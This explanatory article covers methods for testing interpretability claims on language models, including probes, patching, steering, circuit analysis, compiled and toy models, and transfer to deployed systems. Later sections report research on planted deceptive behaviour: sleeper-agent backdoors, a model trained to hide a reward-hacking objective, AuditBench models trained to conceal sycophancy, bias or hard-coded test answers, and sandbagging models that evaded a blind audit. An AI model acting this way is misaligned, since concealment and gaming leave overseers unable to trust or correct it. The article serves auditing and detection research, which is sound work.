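# Testing Interpretability Claims on Deployed Language Models

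## What does an interpretability claim say, and on which models is it tested?

Interpretability research studies what a neural network represents internally and how it computes its outputs. Much of it now concerns large language models, the networks behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. Engineers design the training procedure, but training sets the billions of numbers in the model, so researchers have to work out afterwards what those numbers stand for.

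Interpretability researchers have mostly studied models that few people use, either tiny networks trained on one artificial task or small language models several years old. A deployed model, meaning one that a developer serves to users after the last stage of training, differs from these in many respects. Anyone testing a finding on deployed models has to specify exactly what the finding is and which model it is about.

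### Inside a transformer

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes the standard layer as two modules in sequence. The attention module contains several attention heads, each of which moves information from some token positions to others. A multi-layer perceptron (MLP) then transforms the vector at each position separately.

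Both modules add their results to a running vector at each position, which researchers call the residual stream. Write h(ℓ) for the residual stream after layer ℓ. Leaving out a rescaling step, the layer computes

h′(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + Attn[h(ℓ−1)]

h(ℓ) = h′(ℓ) + MLP[h′(ℓ)]

so the stream at any layer is the starting vector plus everything that heads and MLPs have added up to that point. This makes the transformer convenient to study. A researcher can take one head's contribution out of the sum, or put another in its place, and let the rest of the computation run. The vector at a given layer and token is an activation. From the last activation the model computes an output score (a logit) for every token in its vocabulary, and these scores determine how probable each token is as the next one.

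Single neurons often respond to several seemingly unrelated concepts. Most researchers therefore represent a concept as a direction, or vector, in activation space. The further an activation extends along that direction, the more strongly the concept is present. Barez and colleagues regard this as a useful approximation that holds only in some settings, since researchers have also found representations that no single direction captures.

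### Encoding, use and circuits

Researchers make three kinds of claim about a model's internals: that the model encodes a concept, that it uses the concept, or that a particular circuit carries out a behaviour. They often use the same words for all three.

To test an encoding claim, a researcher trains a probe, a small classifier that predicts a label from the model's activations. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) use refusal as an example in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*. The researcher labels each prompt by whether the model refused (y = 1) or complied (y = 0), then tests whether the activations h at some layer help to predict the label, that is, whether p(y | h) differs from p(y). If they do, Joshi and colleagues conclude only that refusal is decodable from that layer. An earlier layer might carry another concept that both affects h and causes the refusal,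 in which case the probed layer plays no part in the decision.

Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, add two practical worries. Activations have so many dimensions that a probe can easily fit an accidental correlation, and a probe can find only concepts for which somebody has already collected labelled examples. They would use probes to generate hypotheses and other methods to confirm them. But they allow that a correlation alone may be good enough if it still holds on the inputs the probe will be used on. This exception matters for anyone who wants to use a probe as an alarm.

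A claim that the model uses a concept is causal, so researchers test it by changing activations while the model runs. Ablation removes the contribution of a component or direction, for instance by setting it to zero or to its average. Activation patching replaces an activation with the one from a different input and measures the effect on the output. Steering adds a direction to the activations or subtracts it. Researchers have found a direction in the residual stream that steers a model towards or away from refusing. Joshi and colleagues interpret such evidence as showing that intervening at that place changes refusal under the conditions tested, but not that the direction is *the* refusal mechanism or that the effect extends to new jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a model's safeguards). They also point to cases in which a probe predicts a concept accurately, but steering along the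 same direction does not reliably change behaviour.

A circuit claim goes further by naming the model components involved. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) defines a circuit as the smallest set of connected components that is faithful to the model's behaviour on a task. The standard example is indirect object identification. Given "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", a competent model scores "Mary" above "John", and the gap between the two scores measures the behaviour. The claimed circuit includes "name-mover" heads, which copy the correct name to the end of the sentence. To test the circuit, a researcher runs the sentence but replaces the activations on every connection outside the circuit with those from a corrupted version, in which Mary gives the drink. If the model still prefers "Mary", the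 circuit is faithful. Tigges and colleagues accepted the smallest circuit they could find that kept at least 80% of the full model's performance. Such circuits often contain less than 5% of the model's connections.

That threshold applies to an average over a set of prompts. Sharkey and colleagues cite work in which a circuit approximated a model well across a task as a whole but poorly on individual prompts. The claim "this circuit does the task" should probably be read as saying that the circuit does most of the task, most of the time, on sentences built from one template.

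Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) fit less neatly into this scheme. An SAE is a network trained to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few features from a large learned list. SAEs are attractive because nobody has to name the concepts beforehand. A person or another language model looks at the texts on which a feature is active and writes a label for it. According to Joshi and colleagues, this process supports the label only as a prediction of when the feature will be active, and such labels can score well even on random structure. An SAE feature labelled "deception" is thus a candidate for an encoding claim, and ablation or steering is needed to test whether the model uses it.

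### The range of test systems

Toy models are small networks that researchers train or construct for one artificial task, such as addition that wraps around like the hours on a clock, and a person can inspect every weight. Researchers can also compile a simple program directly into a network's weights. Sharkey and colleagues recommend such networks because the true explanation is available for comparison. Toy models lack language, breadth, and the other tasks that share the same neurons in a real model. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a review, cautions that findings from toy models may not apply directly to large real-world networks.

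Even with full access to a toy model, researchers can still explain it incompletely. Barez and colleagues describe small networks that learned group operations, a family of problems from abstract algebra. One team published an explanation of the learned algorithm in 2023. A second team argued in 2024 that this explanation was incomplete and proposed another, and in 2025 a third team showed that both were incomplete.

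Small pretrained models, such as OpenAI's GPT-2 small (2019) and EleutherAI's Pythia models, learned from ordinary text and can do many things passably. Pythia is particularly useful because it comes in sizes from 14 million to 12 billion parameters, and EleutherAI saved 154 snapshots of each model during training on about 300 billion tokens. For the smaller sizes, it also released versions trained from different random starting values. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) compares nine such versions at each of four sizes, an experiment that few other model families permit. However, the tasks studied on small models tend to be easy. Tigges and colleagues chose their four tasks partly because even small models can manage them. Sharkey and colleagues complain that researchers have picked tasks that are simple to define and study, which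 gives a misleading impression of how hard an arbitrary task would be. They call this "streetlight interpretability."

None of this helps much with a trait such as deception, which a small model may not show at all. Researchers therefore train some models to have the trait. Barez and colleagues describe "sleeper agents", models with deceptive behaviour that standard evaluations miss, and a later study that detected the behaviour from the models' activations. Because the researchers know which behaviour they planted, they can count how often a detector is right. They cannot tell from the same experiment whether a trait that arose by itself, in the course of ordinary training, would look the same inside. (Many papers call these models "model organisms". Sharkey and colleagues use that phrase for any standard research subject, in the way that the fruit fly is one for geneticists.)

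Open-weight models, such as Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, have published parameters, so anyone with enough hardware can run them and record their activations. When a company serves such a model to users, the model is also a deployed one, and outsiders can repeat one another's experiments on it. The computation required limits these experiments. Barez and colleagues report that fitting one type of learned description, the cross-layer transcoder, to a model with 9 billion parameters can already take thousands of GPU hours.

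Only the developer of a closed model, and people the developer gives access to, can examine its activations, while everyone else sees only text. The developer can test a claim on the exact model that people use, but researchers without that access cannot repeat the test. To make a claim about the model's internals, they have to rely on the developer's account or study another system as a proxy and argue that the two are alike.

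### What changes in a deployed model

The obvious difference between the models studied and the models deployed is size. Tigges and colleagues searched for circuits in models of 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. They left out Pythia's two largest models, at 6.9 and 12 billion, because the search would have required too much compute. Flagship commercial models are generally far larger than these. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) calls it uncertain whether techniques from smaller models transfer to frontier systems, and notes that the number of patching experiments in a thorough circuit analysis scales poorly with model size.

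The architecture has also changed. In the textbook transformer, each attention head has its own "query", "key" and "value" vectors. It compares the query at one position with the keys at others, and copies the values from the positions that match. Barez and colleagues note that Llama 3 uses a variant called grouped-query attention, in which several heads share keys and values. Altering a shared key affects every head in the group, so a single head's contribution is harder to isolate than in GPT-2.

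Mixture-of-experts models replace the single MLP in a layer with many smaller ones, called experts, and a router selects a few of them for each token. The number of experts ranges from 8 to 256 or more. Barez and colleagues explain that this complicates patching. Changing an activation in one layer may cause routers in later layers to select different experts, and the researcher then cannot easily separate the effect of the patched activation from the effect of the new route. The number of possible routes also enlarges the search for a circuit. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) found that neurons inside experts respond to fewer unrelated concepts than neurons in ordinary MLPs do, and that the gap widens as the router selects a smaller share of the experts. Individual components may therefore be easier to interpret in these models, although the paths between them are harder to trace. *What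 Gets Activated* (2026) observes that earlier interpretability studies largely overlooked how these models operate.

Post-training is the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant that follows some instructions and declines others. Tigges and colleagues note that most circuit research stops at the end of pretraining, and their own study did not test fine-tuned models. Sharkey and colleagues cite evidence that fine-tuning improves abilities mainly by strengthening circuits the model already had. They also cite studies in which fine-tuning masked an ability that simple changes to the model could restore. If both results are typical, a circuit from the pretrained model may well survive post-training, but its presence would be a poor predictor of what the assistant does.

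Test inputs differ from deployment inputs at least as much as the models do. The sentence about John and Mary is thirteen words long, and the behaviour of interest is one token. A conversation with an assistant can run to many pages, and some behaviours appear only across turns. Barez and colleagues give the example of a medical chatbot that tells a user who has fainted to go to hospital, then agrees that it was probably just stress when the user objects. Most circuit methods explain the choice of a specific token, and Barez and colleagues consider summarising the computation behind a behaviour that unfolds over many tokens an open problem. Users also write in slang and in many languages. A steering vector that suppresses toxic text on a curated benchmark may fail on such inputs with no sign that it has failed.

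Many deployed models also use tools. The model writes a search query or code, and a program runs it and returns the result as further input. This input is often long and oddly formatted, and few research prompts resemble it. Finally, companies may serve a model at reduced numerical precision, storing its numbers with fewer digits to save memory and time. The served copy's activations then differ slightly from those of the laboratory copy. The difference may well be harmless for most findings, but it could affect a probe with a finely set threshold, and only testing the served copy would show whether it does.

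### True of this model, true of another

When a finding from a small model does not hold on a deployed one, either the finding was never true of the small model, or it was true there and the deployed model works differently. These explanations call for different remedies.

Whether a claim is true of the model studied depends on the interventions, the prompts, and how much of the model the researchers examined. Negative claims are especially easy to overstate. Barez and colleagues describe a hypothetical team that analyzes 30% of a model's computations and announces "we found no deception circuit", although the circuit could be in the other 70%. They would have the team report instead that it found no such circuit among, for example, the components with the top 10% of importance scores. Steering vectors often weaken when the same model is given related tasks, which means the original claim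 applied to a narrower range of inputs than it seemed to.

Whether a claim about one model holds for another is a sampling problem. Trott defines a model instance by its architecture, initial parameters and training data. Researchers study a handful of instances and usually hope to learn about language models in general, but the field has no clear account of what a representative sample would be, or of what makes circuits in two models the same. The sample so far is narrow. In early 2025, Sharkey and colleagues reported that the vast majority of mechanistic work covered just three model families: convolutional image models, BERT-style text models and GPT-style text models.

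Under Trott's definition, a chat model is a different instance from the pretrained model it came from, because it has learned from additional data, so even extending a claim from one to the other requires evidence. A copy served at reduced precision counts as the same instance as the original because it has the same architecture, initial parameters and training data, although its activations differ slightly.

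## What can be learned from models built with a known answer?

When a model learned from ordinary text, it is hard to establish whether a claim is true even of that model. Researchers can check that a proposed circuit correctly predicts the effects of interventions, but they do not know which algorithm the model really uses, so they cannot tell whether the explanation is right. Some have judged methods against circuits that other people worked out by hand. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) object in *InterpBench* that these circuits are not completely faithful. A method could therefore score worse for finding something that the earlier researchers had missed.

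Researchers therefore also build models with a known answer, either by putting an algorithm into a network's weights or by training a trait into a language model.

### Compiling a program into a transformer

Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023), in *Tracr*, describe a compiler that takes a short program and produces the weights of a transformer that runs it. The programs are in RASP, a language whose instructions correspond to the parts of a transformer. One type of instruction changes the value at each position separately, as an MLP does. The other selects certain positions and averages their values, which is roughly the job of an attention head. This program computes, at each position, what fraction of the tokens so far are "x":

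```
is_x = (tokens == "x")
prevs = select(indices, indices, <=)
frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)
```

On the input "x a c x", the first line gives 1, 0, 0, 1, and the last gives 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2.

Tracr turns each operation into an attention or MLP block from a hand-written library and arranges the blocks in layers so that every operation comes after the ones it depends on. It also gives each variable its own dimensions in the residual stream. The compiled model for this program has a residual stream of 14 dimensions, of which twelve hold the input, one holds `is_x` and one holds `frac_prevs`. The first MLP writes `is_x`, the second attention layer writes `frac_prevs`, and the other two layers do nothing. An interpretability method is therefore wrong if it attributes the computation of `is_x` to the second attention layer.

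Compiled models are much tidier than ordinary transformers. Most of their weights are zero, and the variables in the residual stream can be read one by one. A method might succeed only because of this tidiness, so Lindner and colleagues treat a good score on compiled models as a minimum requirement.

### Training a known circuit into a network

InterpBench is an attempt to build models that have known circuits but are less tidy than compiled ones. Gupta and colleagues trained a new transformer to implement each of 85 circuits compiled by Tracr, and another to implement a simplified version of the circuit for indirect object identification.

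They assigned every variable in the known circuit to a component of the new network. The training then relies on swaps. The researchers run the network on an input b, but give one component the activation it would have had on another input s. They make the same swap in the known circuit and penalise any difference between the outputs. Write C for the known circuit, N for the network, V for a variable and Π(V) for the component assigned to it. The penalty, summed over pairs of inputs, is

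Loss( C[b; V ← s], N[b; Π(V) ← s] )

This penalty alone has a loophole. Suppose the network should compute 3x + 2 and has three nodes, of which only one belongs to the circuit. The network can give correct answers and pass every swap while the two other nodes also contribute to the output. Gupta and colleagues therefore added a penalty for components U with no assigned variable:

Loss( y(b), N[b; U ← s] )

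where y(b) is the correct output for b. Swapping an unassigned component should change nothing. They trained each of the 16 networks in their main evaluation until it passed both tests on all the validation data. The finished networks have weights distributed much like those of an ordinary trained transformer.

Researchers can then score a circuit-finding method by varying its threshold, so that it keeps more or fewer connections, and counting how many of the kept connections belong to the true circuit and how many do not. The score is the area under the resulting curve, with 1 for perfect separation and 0.5 for chance. ACDC, which tries removing connections one at a time and keeps those whose removal changes the output, did significantly better than subnetwork probing, which learns which components it can mask. A randomly chosen ACDC score would beat a randomly chosen subnetwork probing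 score about 74% of the time. An earlier comparison, which used hand-made circuits as the answer key, had found the two methods about equally good. Edge attribution patching, which estimates each connection's effect from gradients, did poorly, but a version that averages gradients over several points was statistically indistinguishable from ACDC.

This ranking may partly result from how the networks were trained. Gupta and colleagues noticed that their networks had very small gradients, possibly because the networks were trained to perfect scores, and small gradients would put gradient-based methods at a disadvantage. They argue that a method that cannot find the circuit in these small networks will not give faithful results on state-of-the-art language models either. That seems a little too strong if the method failed because of a property that ordinary models lack. The researchers also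 found that components outside the circuit affected the output when they set activations to zero instead of swapping them. They suggest that the circuits may not be entirely correct, but they also note that many researchers consider setting activations to zero an unreliable test.

### Several explanations that pass

Scoring a method against one circuit assumes there is only one circuit to find. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) checked this assumption in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, using networks so small that they could list the candidate explanations and test each one.

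Their main example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons, trained to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. To find circuits, they ran each possible subnetwork alone, with everything else deleted, and 85 reproduced XOR perfectly. They then tried to interpret each neuron in those circuits as a logic gate, consistent with the neurons feeding into it. The circuits had an average of 535.8 valid interpretations each, or 45,543 in total.

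Méloux and colleagues also searched in the other direction, starting from two candidate algorithms. A network can compute XOR in several ways. For example, it could combine "A or B" with "A and B", or "A without B" with "B without A". The researchers swapped activations between inputs and looked for groups of neurons that behaved exactly like the intermediate steps of either candidate. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm. By the field's usual standards, the network implements both algorithms, in many places.

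The number of explanations grew quickly with network size. When the hidden layers went from two neurons to five, the median number of interpreted circuits rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of matches for known algorithms rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one interpreted circuit. These counts are too low, since the researchers had the resources to test only the sparser circuits. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, at least up to four gates. A language model is vastly larger than these networks, which suggests more explanations, but it also performs vastly more tasks, which suggests fewer, so neither trend supports a confident extrapolation.

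Méloux and colleagues also tried one larger network, which distinguished handwritten zeros from ones. They could enumerate circuits only in its last few layers, where they found 3,209 that worked. Any valid circuit in the earlier layers could continue through any of these, so the whole network has either no valid circuit or at least 3,209. But the layers they searched still had only three neurons each. They accept that the problem might not arise in large language models, and ask anyone who believes this to show why.

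Some evidence now comes from small language models. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, studied a copying task in five Pythia models of 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. After seeing a sequence such as A B C D and later A B C, the model should predict D. They ran ACDC on sequences of rare tokens, common tokens and two frequency bands in between, and on a mixed control set, three times for each model and condition. The 75 circuits differed in their connections, and the ones for rare tokens were systematically larger. On their own, these differences would suggest that the models copy rare and common tokens differently.

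Bayat Makou and colleagues tested the circuits on one another's inputs, and the results contradicted this conclusion. Connections that ACDC had selected for only one band also helped on the others. In every model above 70 million parameters, the connections shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The circuits varied even between repeated runs on the same band. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, the researchers trained small transformers to follow two separate rules. The tests found two mechanisms in those models.

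This is a milder problem than the one in the XOR networks. The copying circuits appear to be different samples of the same computation, whereas "A or B" and "A without B" are different intermediate steps. But Bayat Makou and colleagues compared connections between whole components, so they could have missed differences between token positions or individual features. They also found that the usual circuit test is lenient, because it keeps all the outgoing connections of every component that sends a selected connection. This raised apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected connections.

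Méloux and colleagues allow that an explanation may not need to be unique if it is only meant to predict a model's behaviour or help somebody control it. But having several explanations can make control harder, because if several circuits are each sufficient for a behaviour, removing one may leave the behaviour intact. Choosing the sparsest circuit did not single out one explanation in their experiments, and they see little reason to reject a rival algorithm because it needs one more node. They would rather require an explanation to account for the components it leaves out, or to pass several different kinds of test. Bayat Makou and colleagues suggest a more immediately practical method, which is to repeat the search and keep the connections that most runs select.

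### Planting a behaviour in a language model

None of these networks has a trait that a safety researcher would look for, such as deception or a hidden loyalty. To study such traits, researchers use language models with a planted behaviour.

In 2024, Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained "sleeper agents", models with a backdoor, which is a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger. Probes detected the backdoor, and *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) lists them among the earlier methods that use a model's internals. However, the researchers using the probes knew which behaviour to look for, while someone examining a new model before release may not know that there is a problem.

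In a blind test in 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden objective, a form of reward hacking (scoring well in training without doing what the score is supposed to measure), and then trained it to conceal this. Four teams who did not know the objective then investigated the model with auditing tools, and three of them found it. But in a later blind audit by Jordan Taylor and colleagues, inputs and outputs alone were not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed on tests.

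Three out of four is encouraging, but the result comes from one model, and the teams cannot repeat the test once they know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore replaced the human teams with an AI agent and the single model with 56. They started from Llama 3.3 70B Instruct and planted one of 14 behaviours in each copy. The behaviours include flattering the user, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and giving Anthropic researchers only positive feedback while treating everyone else normally.

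They planted each behaviour in some models by training them on 3,000 conversations that demonstrate it, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. They trained other models on 40,000 synthetic documents describing fictional evaluations in which the model had shown the behaviour. Many of these models readily described their behaviour when asked, which would make an audit too easy. The researchers collected the prompts that had produced these admissions and trained the models not to admit the behaviour in response. Some models learned only from corrected answers (supervised fine-tuning). Others learned from both the corrected answers and the original admissions, which were marked as bad, using a method called KTO. The KTO models revealed their behaviour less often.

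The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. It could chat with the target, and in most runs it also had one other tool. At the end it submitted ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if any of them described the planted behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues ran this 16 times for each pairing of a target with one of 13 tool configurations.

Several tools use only the model's text. With prefilling, the agent writes the first words of the model's answer. With user sampling, the model writes the user's next message instead of its own reply. With text completion, the model continues raw text with no chat format. In the "scaffolded" versions, another language model generates many varied prompts for the tool. Petri, an automated auditor, supplies summaries of conversations it has already held with the target model.

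| Tool added to ordinary chat | Runs that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Scaffolded text completion | 58.0% |
| Scaffolded user sampling | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded prefilling | 51.6% |
| The same three without scaffolding | 34.5–35.0% |
| Petri summaries | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

Five tools used the model's activations: SAE features, two kinds of steering, the logit lens (which converts activations from a middle layer into token predictions) and activation oracles (models trained to describe another model's activations in plain language). They raised the agent's average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the document-trained models that had learned concealment from corrected answers, but made almost no difference on the matching models trained on conversations. On the KTO models, the agent did slightly worse with them than without. Scaffolding also did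 little for the hardest targets, the KTO models trained on conversations, where no tool of any kind improved the success rate by more than 2.1 percentage points.

SAEs gave little benefit overall, but they helped markedly with one target, a planted scepticism towards AI regulation. The agent recognised it in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, in 8 with SAE features, and in 15 each with scaffolded prefilling and scaffolded text completion. This is not a clean test, because the target was one of twelve on which Sheshadri and colleagues had tuned their tools.

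These figures measure how well a particular agent did with each tool. In one model, trained to hard-code answers to programming tests, the SAE found features about the format of competitive programming problems. This was a good clue, but the agent asked generic questions about coding and missed the behaviour. Models steered towards honesty often reported faults they did not have, and the agent wasted time on these. In two thirds of the runs where agents had plain text completion, they never used it. Sheshadri and colleagues think that more capable agents may narrow the gap. AuditBench therefore shows that access to activations did not help this auditor much, but it is weaker evidence about whether the activations contained the answer.

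### Traces of narrow training

The opposite worry is that activations reveal the answer too plainly. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* that training a model on one narrow subject leaves traces that would be absent if the model had acquired the trait in ordinary training.

They ran a model before and after narrow training on the same 10,000 pieces of unrelated text and subtracted the activations at a middle layer:

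δ(j) = h_after(j) − h_before(j)

for each of the first five token positions j. They then averaged over the texts. Since the texts have nothing to do with the training subject, one might expect the average difference to be meaningless. But when they translated it into tokens, between 20% and 80% of the top twenty were relevant to the training subject, depending on the model and the type of training. Adding the difference to the model's activations also made the model write text like its training data. A model trained on false facts about baking, when asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, produced something headed "Science in a Glass: Cake Baking Method".

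The researchers tested 33 narrowly trained models, derived from seven original models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Some had learned false facts, and others had learned to give bad advice, express a love of cats or hide a secret word in a guessing game. The researchers gave the information about activation differences to an agent based on GPT-5 and asked it what each model had learned. The agent identified the general subject in 82% of cases without asking the model any questions, and in 91% after asking five. An agent without access to activations identified it in only 39% of cases, even with fifty questions.

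This method detected few or no traces of broad training of the kind that turns a text predictor into a chat assistant. The traces of narrow training were strong enough to remain readable even when Minder and colleagues compared the narrowly trained model with the original text predictor, a comparison that also included the effects of all the chat training. This contrast is the main reason to doubt that success on a planted trait will carry over to deployed models. A developer could make the same comparison using earlier copies of its own model, but a trait that emerged from a large and varied training set would probably leave much fainter traces.

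Minder and colleagues suspect overfitting. If every training example is about cakes, the model can lower its training loss by representing cakes all the time, whatever the input. They tested this by replacing the activation with

P h_before + (I − P) h_after

where P projects onto the average difference. This restores the old activation along that one direction and leaves the rest alone. Performance on the narrow training data got worse in all three models they tested. On ordinary text, it improved in two of them. In the third, it became slightly worse, but by no more than it did when they replaced activations along unrelated directions.

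The obvious remedy is more varied training data. Adding one ordinary text for every ten narrow ones was enough to weaken the traces considerably. With equal amounts of each, none of the agents could reliably identify the subject any more. But the added text also made training less effective at implanting the false facts, especially in Llama 3.2 1B, where the smallest amount removed the traces along with some of the planted belief. Using fewer training examples had the same drawback. The researchers also tried ablating the concept during training, which helped only a little. They advise mixing in as much unrelated data as possible without losing the planted trait.

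Sheshadri and colleagues accept that the AuditBench models may be unusually easy to audit, and their results fit this objection fairly well. The activation-based tools helped on models trained on documents about a single behaviour, but hardly at all on models whose training data was half ordinary conversation. However, tools that use only text also did much better on the document-trained models, so traces in the activations cannot be the whole explanation. Some natural traits might even be easier to detect than the AuditBench behaviours, because the AuditBench models were explicitly trained in concealment, while a model that merely flatters people may not hide it.

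### The case for small systems

Supporters of studying small systems argue that basic science rarely begins with the most complicated object available. This is their reply to the common objection that nobody has shown their results to apply to large language models. Mendel worked out rules of inheritance on peas, whose traits he could isolate and count. Medical researchers test drugs on mice because they can run controlled experiments on them, although many drugs that cure mice fail in people. Similarly, a researcher who trains a small network on a known Boolean formula can ask whether it learned the natural decomposition or a shortcut, and whether another training run produces the same mechanism. The researcher knows what a complete explanation looks like, and can then ask which parts of it apply to larger models. Lindner and colleagues compare developing interpretability tools without known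 answers to inventing a microscope lens without ever being able to point it at a familiar shape.

The XOR networks show the value of this approach, since nobody could have counted 45,543 interpretations in a language model. They also suggest that the supporters are a little optimistic about how well we understand even the smallest networks.

Some researchers would rather study a toy model than study a real model on one narrow task, such as the sentences about John and Mary. Their concern is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions by letting the features' directions overlap. On a narrow set of prompts, the circuit looks clean because most of the overlapping features are inactive, but broader inputs activate other features in the same components, and the explanation may then be misleading. A toy model trained only on the narrow task has no broader inputs,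 so an explanation of it is more likely to be true.

This argument is limited because a language model, unlike a toy network with plenty of spare capacity, cannot keep its features separate. If the overlap affects how a model computes, the mechanism in the toy network may not be the one a language model uses for the same task. Google DeepMind's interpretability team, for example, has argued for working directly on modern models.

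Lindner and colleagues studied this on a very small scale. They trained a matrix to compress the residual stream of compiled models into fewer dimensions, leaving the other weights unchanged. They trained it so that the compressed model would match the original at every layer and in its final output. The model that computes the fraction of "x" tokens went from 14 dimensions to 6 without losing accuracy. In a version with 8 dimensions, the variables that matter for the task mostly kept their own dimensions, the unneeded letters disappeared, and the codes for token position overlapped.

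A second model, which sorts a list of numbers, behaved differently. After compression it still sorted almost perfectly, but the outputs of its layers no longer matched those of the original (their average cosine similarity was about 0.8, where 1 is a perfect match). The original had a separate dimension for each position a number might move to. The compressed model seems to have replaced these with a single quantity that grows with the position. The compiler's labels therefore no longer described the model exactly.

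## How is a claim tested by changing activations inside the model?

Researchers can change a model's activations and check whether the output changes as their claim predicts, even when they have no known answer to compare the claim against. They can do this on any open-weight model, including post-trained chat models with billions of parameters. But the change can itself make the model behave abnormally, so a striking effect is not always evidence for the claim.

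### What a probe leaves open

A probe can read information that later layers never use. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) reports an apparent example. In trials where a language model had picked the wrong answer, a probe identified the right answer from the last layer's activations 73.9% of the time, about 37 times the chance rate. The paper interprets this to mean that the answer was present but not used.

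A probe that finds the correct answer on trials the model gets wrong does not show where the model failed to use that information, or whether the information affected anything. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) gives the example of a hypothetical model that chooses between two answers and always gives answer 0 the higher score. The score for answer 1 is slightly higher when 1 is correct than when 0 is correct, but it never wins. A probe can then be right on every trial the model gets wrong, even though the information reached the output scores intact and the model went wrong only in choosing between them.

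A failed probe is also inconclusive, because the model may use information that the probe didn't find. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) describes a vision transformer that counts objects. In its middle layers, patching the activations at the objects' positions changed the count, although probes found little information about the count there. In the final layer, probes read the count accurately from those positions, but patching them had no effect.

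Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, compared what a probe can read from the activations of a chat model, Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, with what the model uses to answer. They instructed the model to judge factual statements incorrectly and took a probe that reads truth from its activations. They then split the activations into SAE features and ranked them by how closely each aligned with the probe's direction and, separately, by how sensitive the model's answer was to each. Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings. Ablating 16 features that ranked high on both lists flipped 13% of the model's answers, and ablating 54 flipped 27%. Ablating features that ranked high only for alignment with the probe flipped about 6%, and ablating random features flipped 1%.

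The shared features had an advantage partly because the researchers picked them for their influence on the answer. The advantage shrank, to 12.2% against 8.5%, when the researchers chose the features using half of the statements and tested them on the other half. The more useful result is that the features closest to the probe's direction had little effect. Removing the shared features also didn't make the model honest, since 86 of 90 flips in one test went from "true" to "false".

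### Ablation, patching and steering

Ablation is easy to run but unspecific. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) discusses a model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The activations on this prompt encode that the text is English, that it states a location, and that the landmark is the Colosseum. If setting a component to zero ruins the answer, the model needed that component for at least one of these, but the experiment does not show which. Researchers should therefore repeat the ablation on unrelated tasks, because a component that every task depends on is not specific to recalling landmarks.

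Activation patching is more targeted. The researcher runs the model on a clean prompt, "The Colosseum is in", and a corrupted one, "The Louvre is in", then copies one component's activation from one run into the other. The prompts differ only in the landmark, so the patch can only have an effect through that difference. If the second prompt were instead an Italian translation of the first, the researcher would be looking for where the model represents the prompt's language. In *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) therefore consider that the choice of the second prompt largely defines the task.

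Researchers usually score a patch by how much of the gap between the two runs it closes:

score = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

Each term is an output measure, here the logit for "Rome" minus the logit for "Paris". In an invented example, this difference is 3.0 on the clean prompt and −1.0 on the corrupted one. Copying one head's clean activation into the corrupted run raises the difference to 2.0, so the score is (2.0 + 1.0) / (3.0 + 1.0) = 0.75.

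Restoring three quarters of the gap does not show that the head is responsible for three quarters of the behaviour. Scores for different components need not add up to 1, and they depend on the direction of the copying. Copying clean activations into a corrupted run, called denoising, tests whether a component is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Copying corrupted activations into a clean run, called noising, tests whether it is necessary. If a behaviour requires both components A and B, corrupting either one breaks it, but restoring only one has no effect. If either component is enough, restoring one brings the behaviour back, but corrupting only one has no effect. Patching in only one direction can therefore miss some of the components involved.

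A component can also get a high denoising score even though the model needs other components to produce the answer. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An early head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron responds to the combination. Restoring only the neuron's clean activation brings back the answer, because that activation already reflects what the head copied. Noising the head would show that the model needs it too. Path patching, which changes only what one component receives from another, can then show how the two are connected.

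In steering, the researcher replaces the activation h with h + αv, where v is a direction and α sets the strength. If the behaviour changes, later layers respond to v at that strength. This does not show that the model ordinarily relies on v, or even that activations vary much along v on ordinary inputs. To support the claim that the model uses v, the researcher should also test whether the behaviour weakens when v is removed from the activations on inputs where the behaviour occurs naturally. A developer who steers a model away from recognising an evaluation may care only whether the behaviour changes, but still has to check that steering has not damaged something else.

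### The cost of patching every component

Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers with 32 attention heads each, so patching every head separately takes 1,024 runs for one pair of prompts and 102,400 runs for a hundred pairs. Patching individual neurons or SAE features separately would take far more runs, because there are far more of them than heads.

Attribution patching replaces these runs with an estimate. Let a be a component's activation in the run to be patched, a′ its activation on the other prompt, and M the output measure. With δ = a′ − a, the true effect of the patch is

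Δ = M(a + δ) − M(a)

and the estimate is

Δ̂ = ∇M(a) · δ

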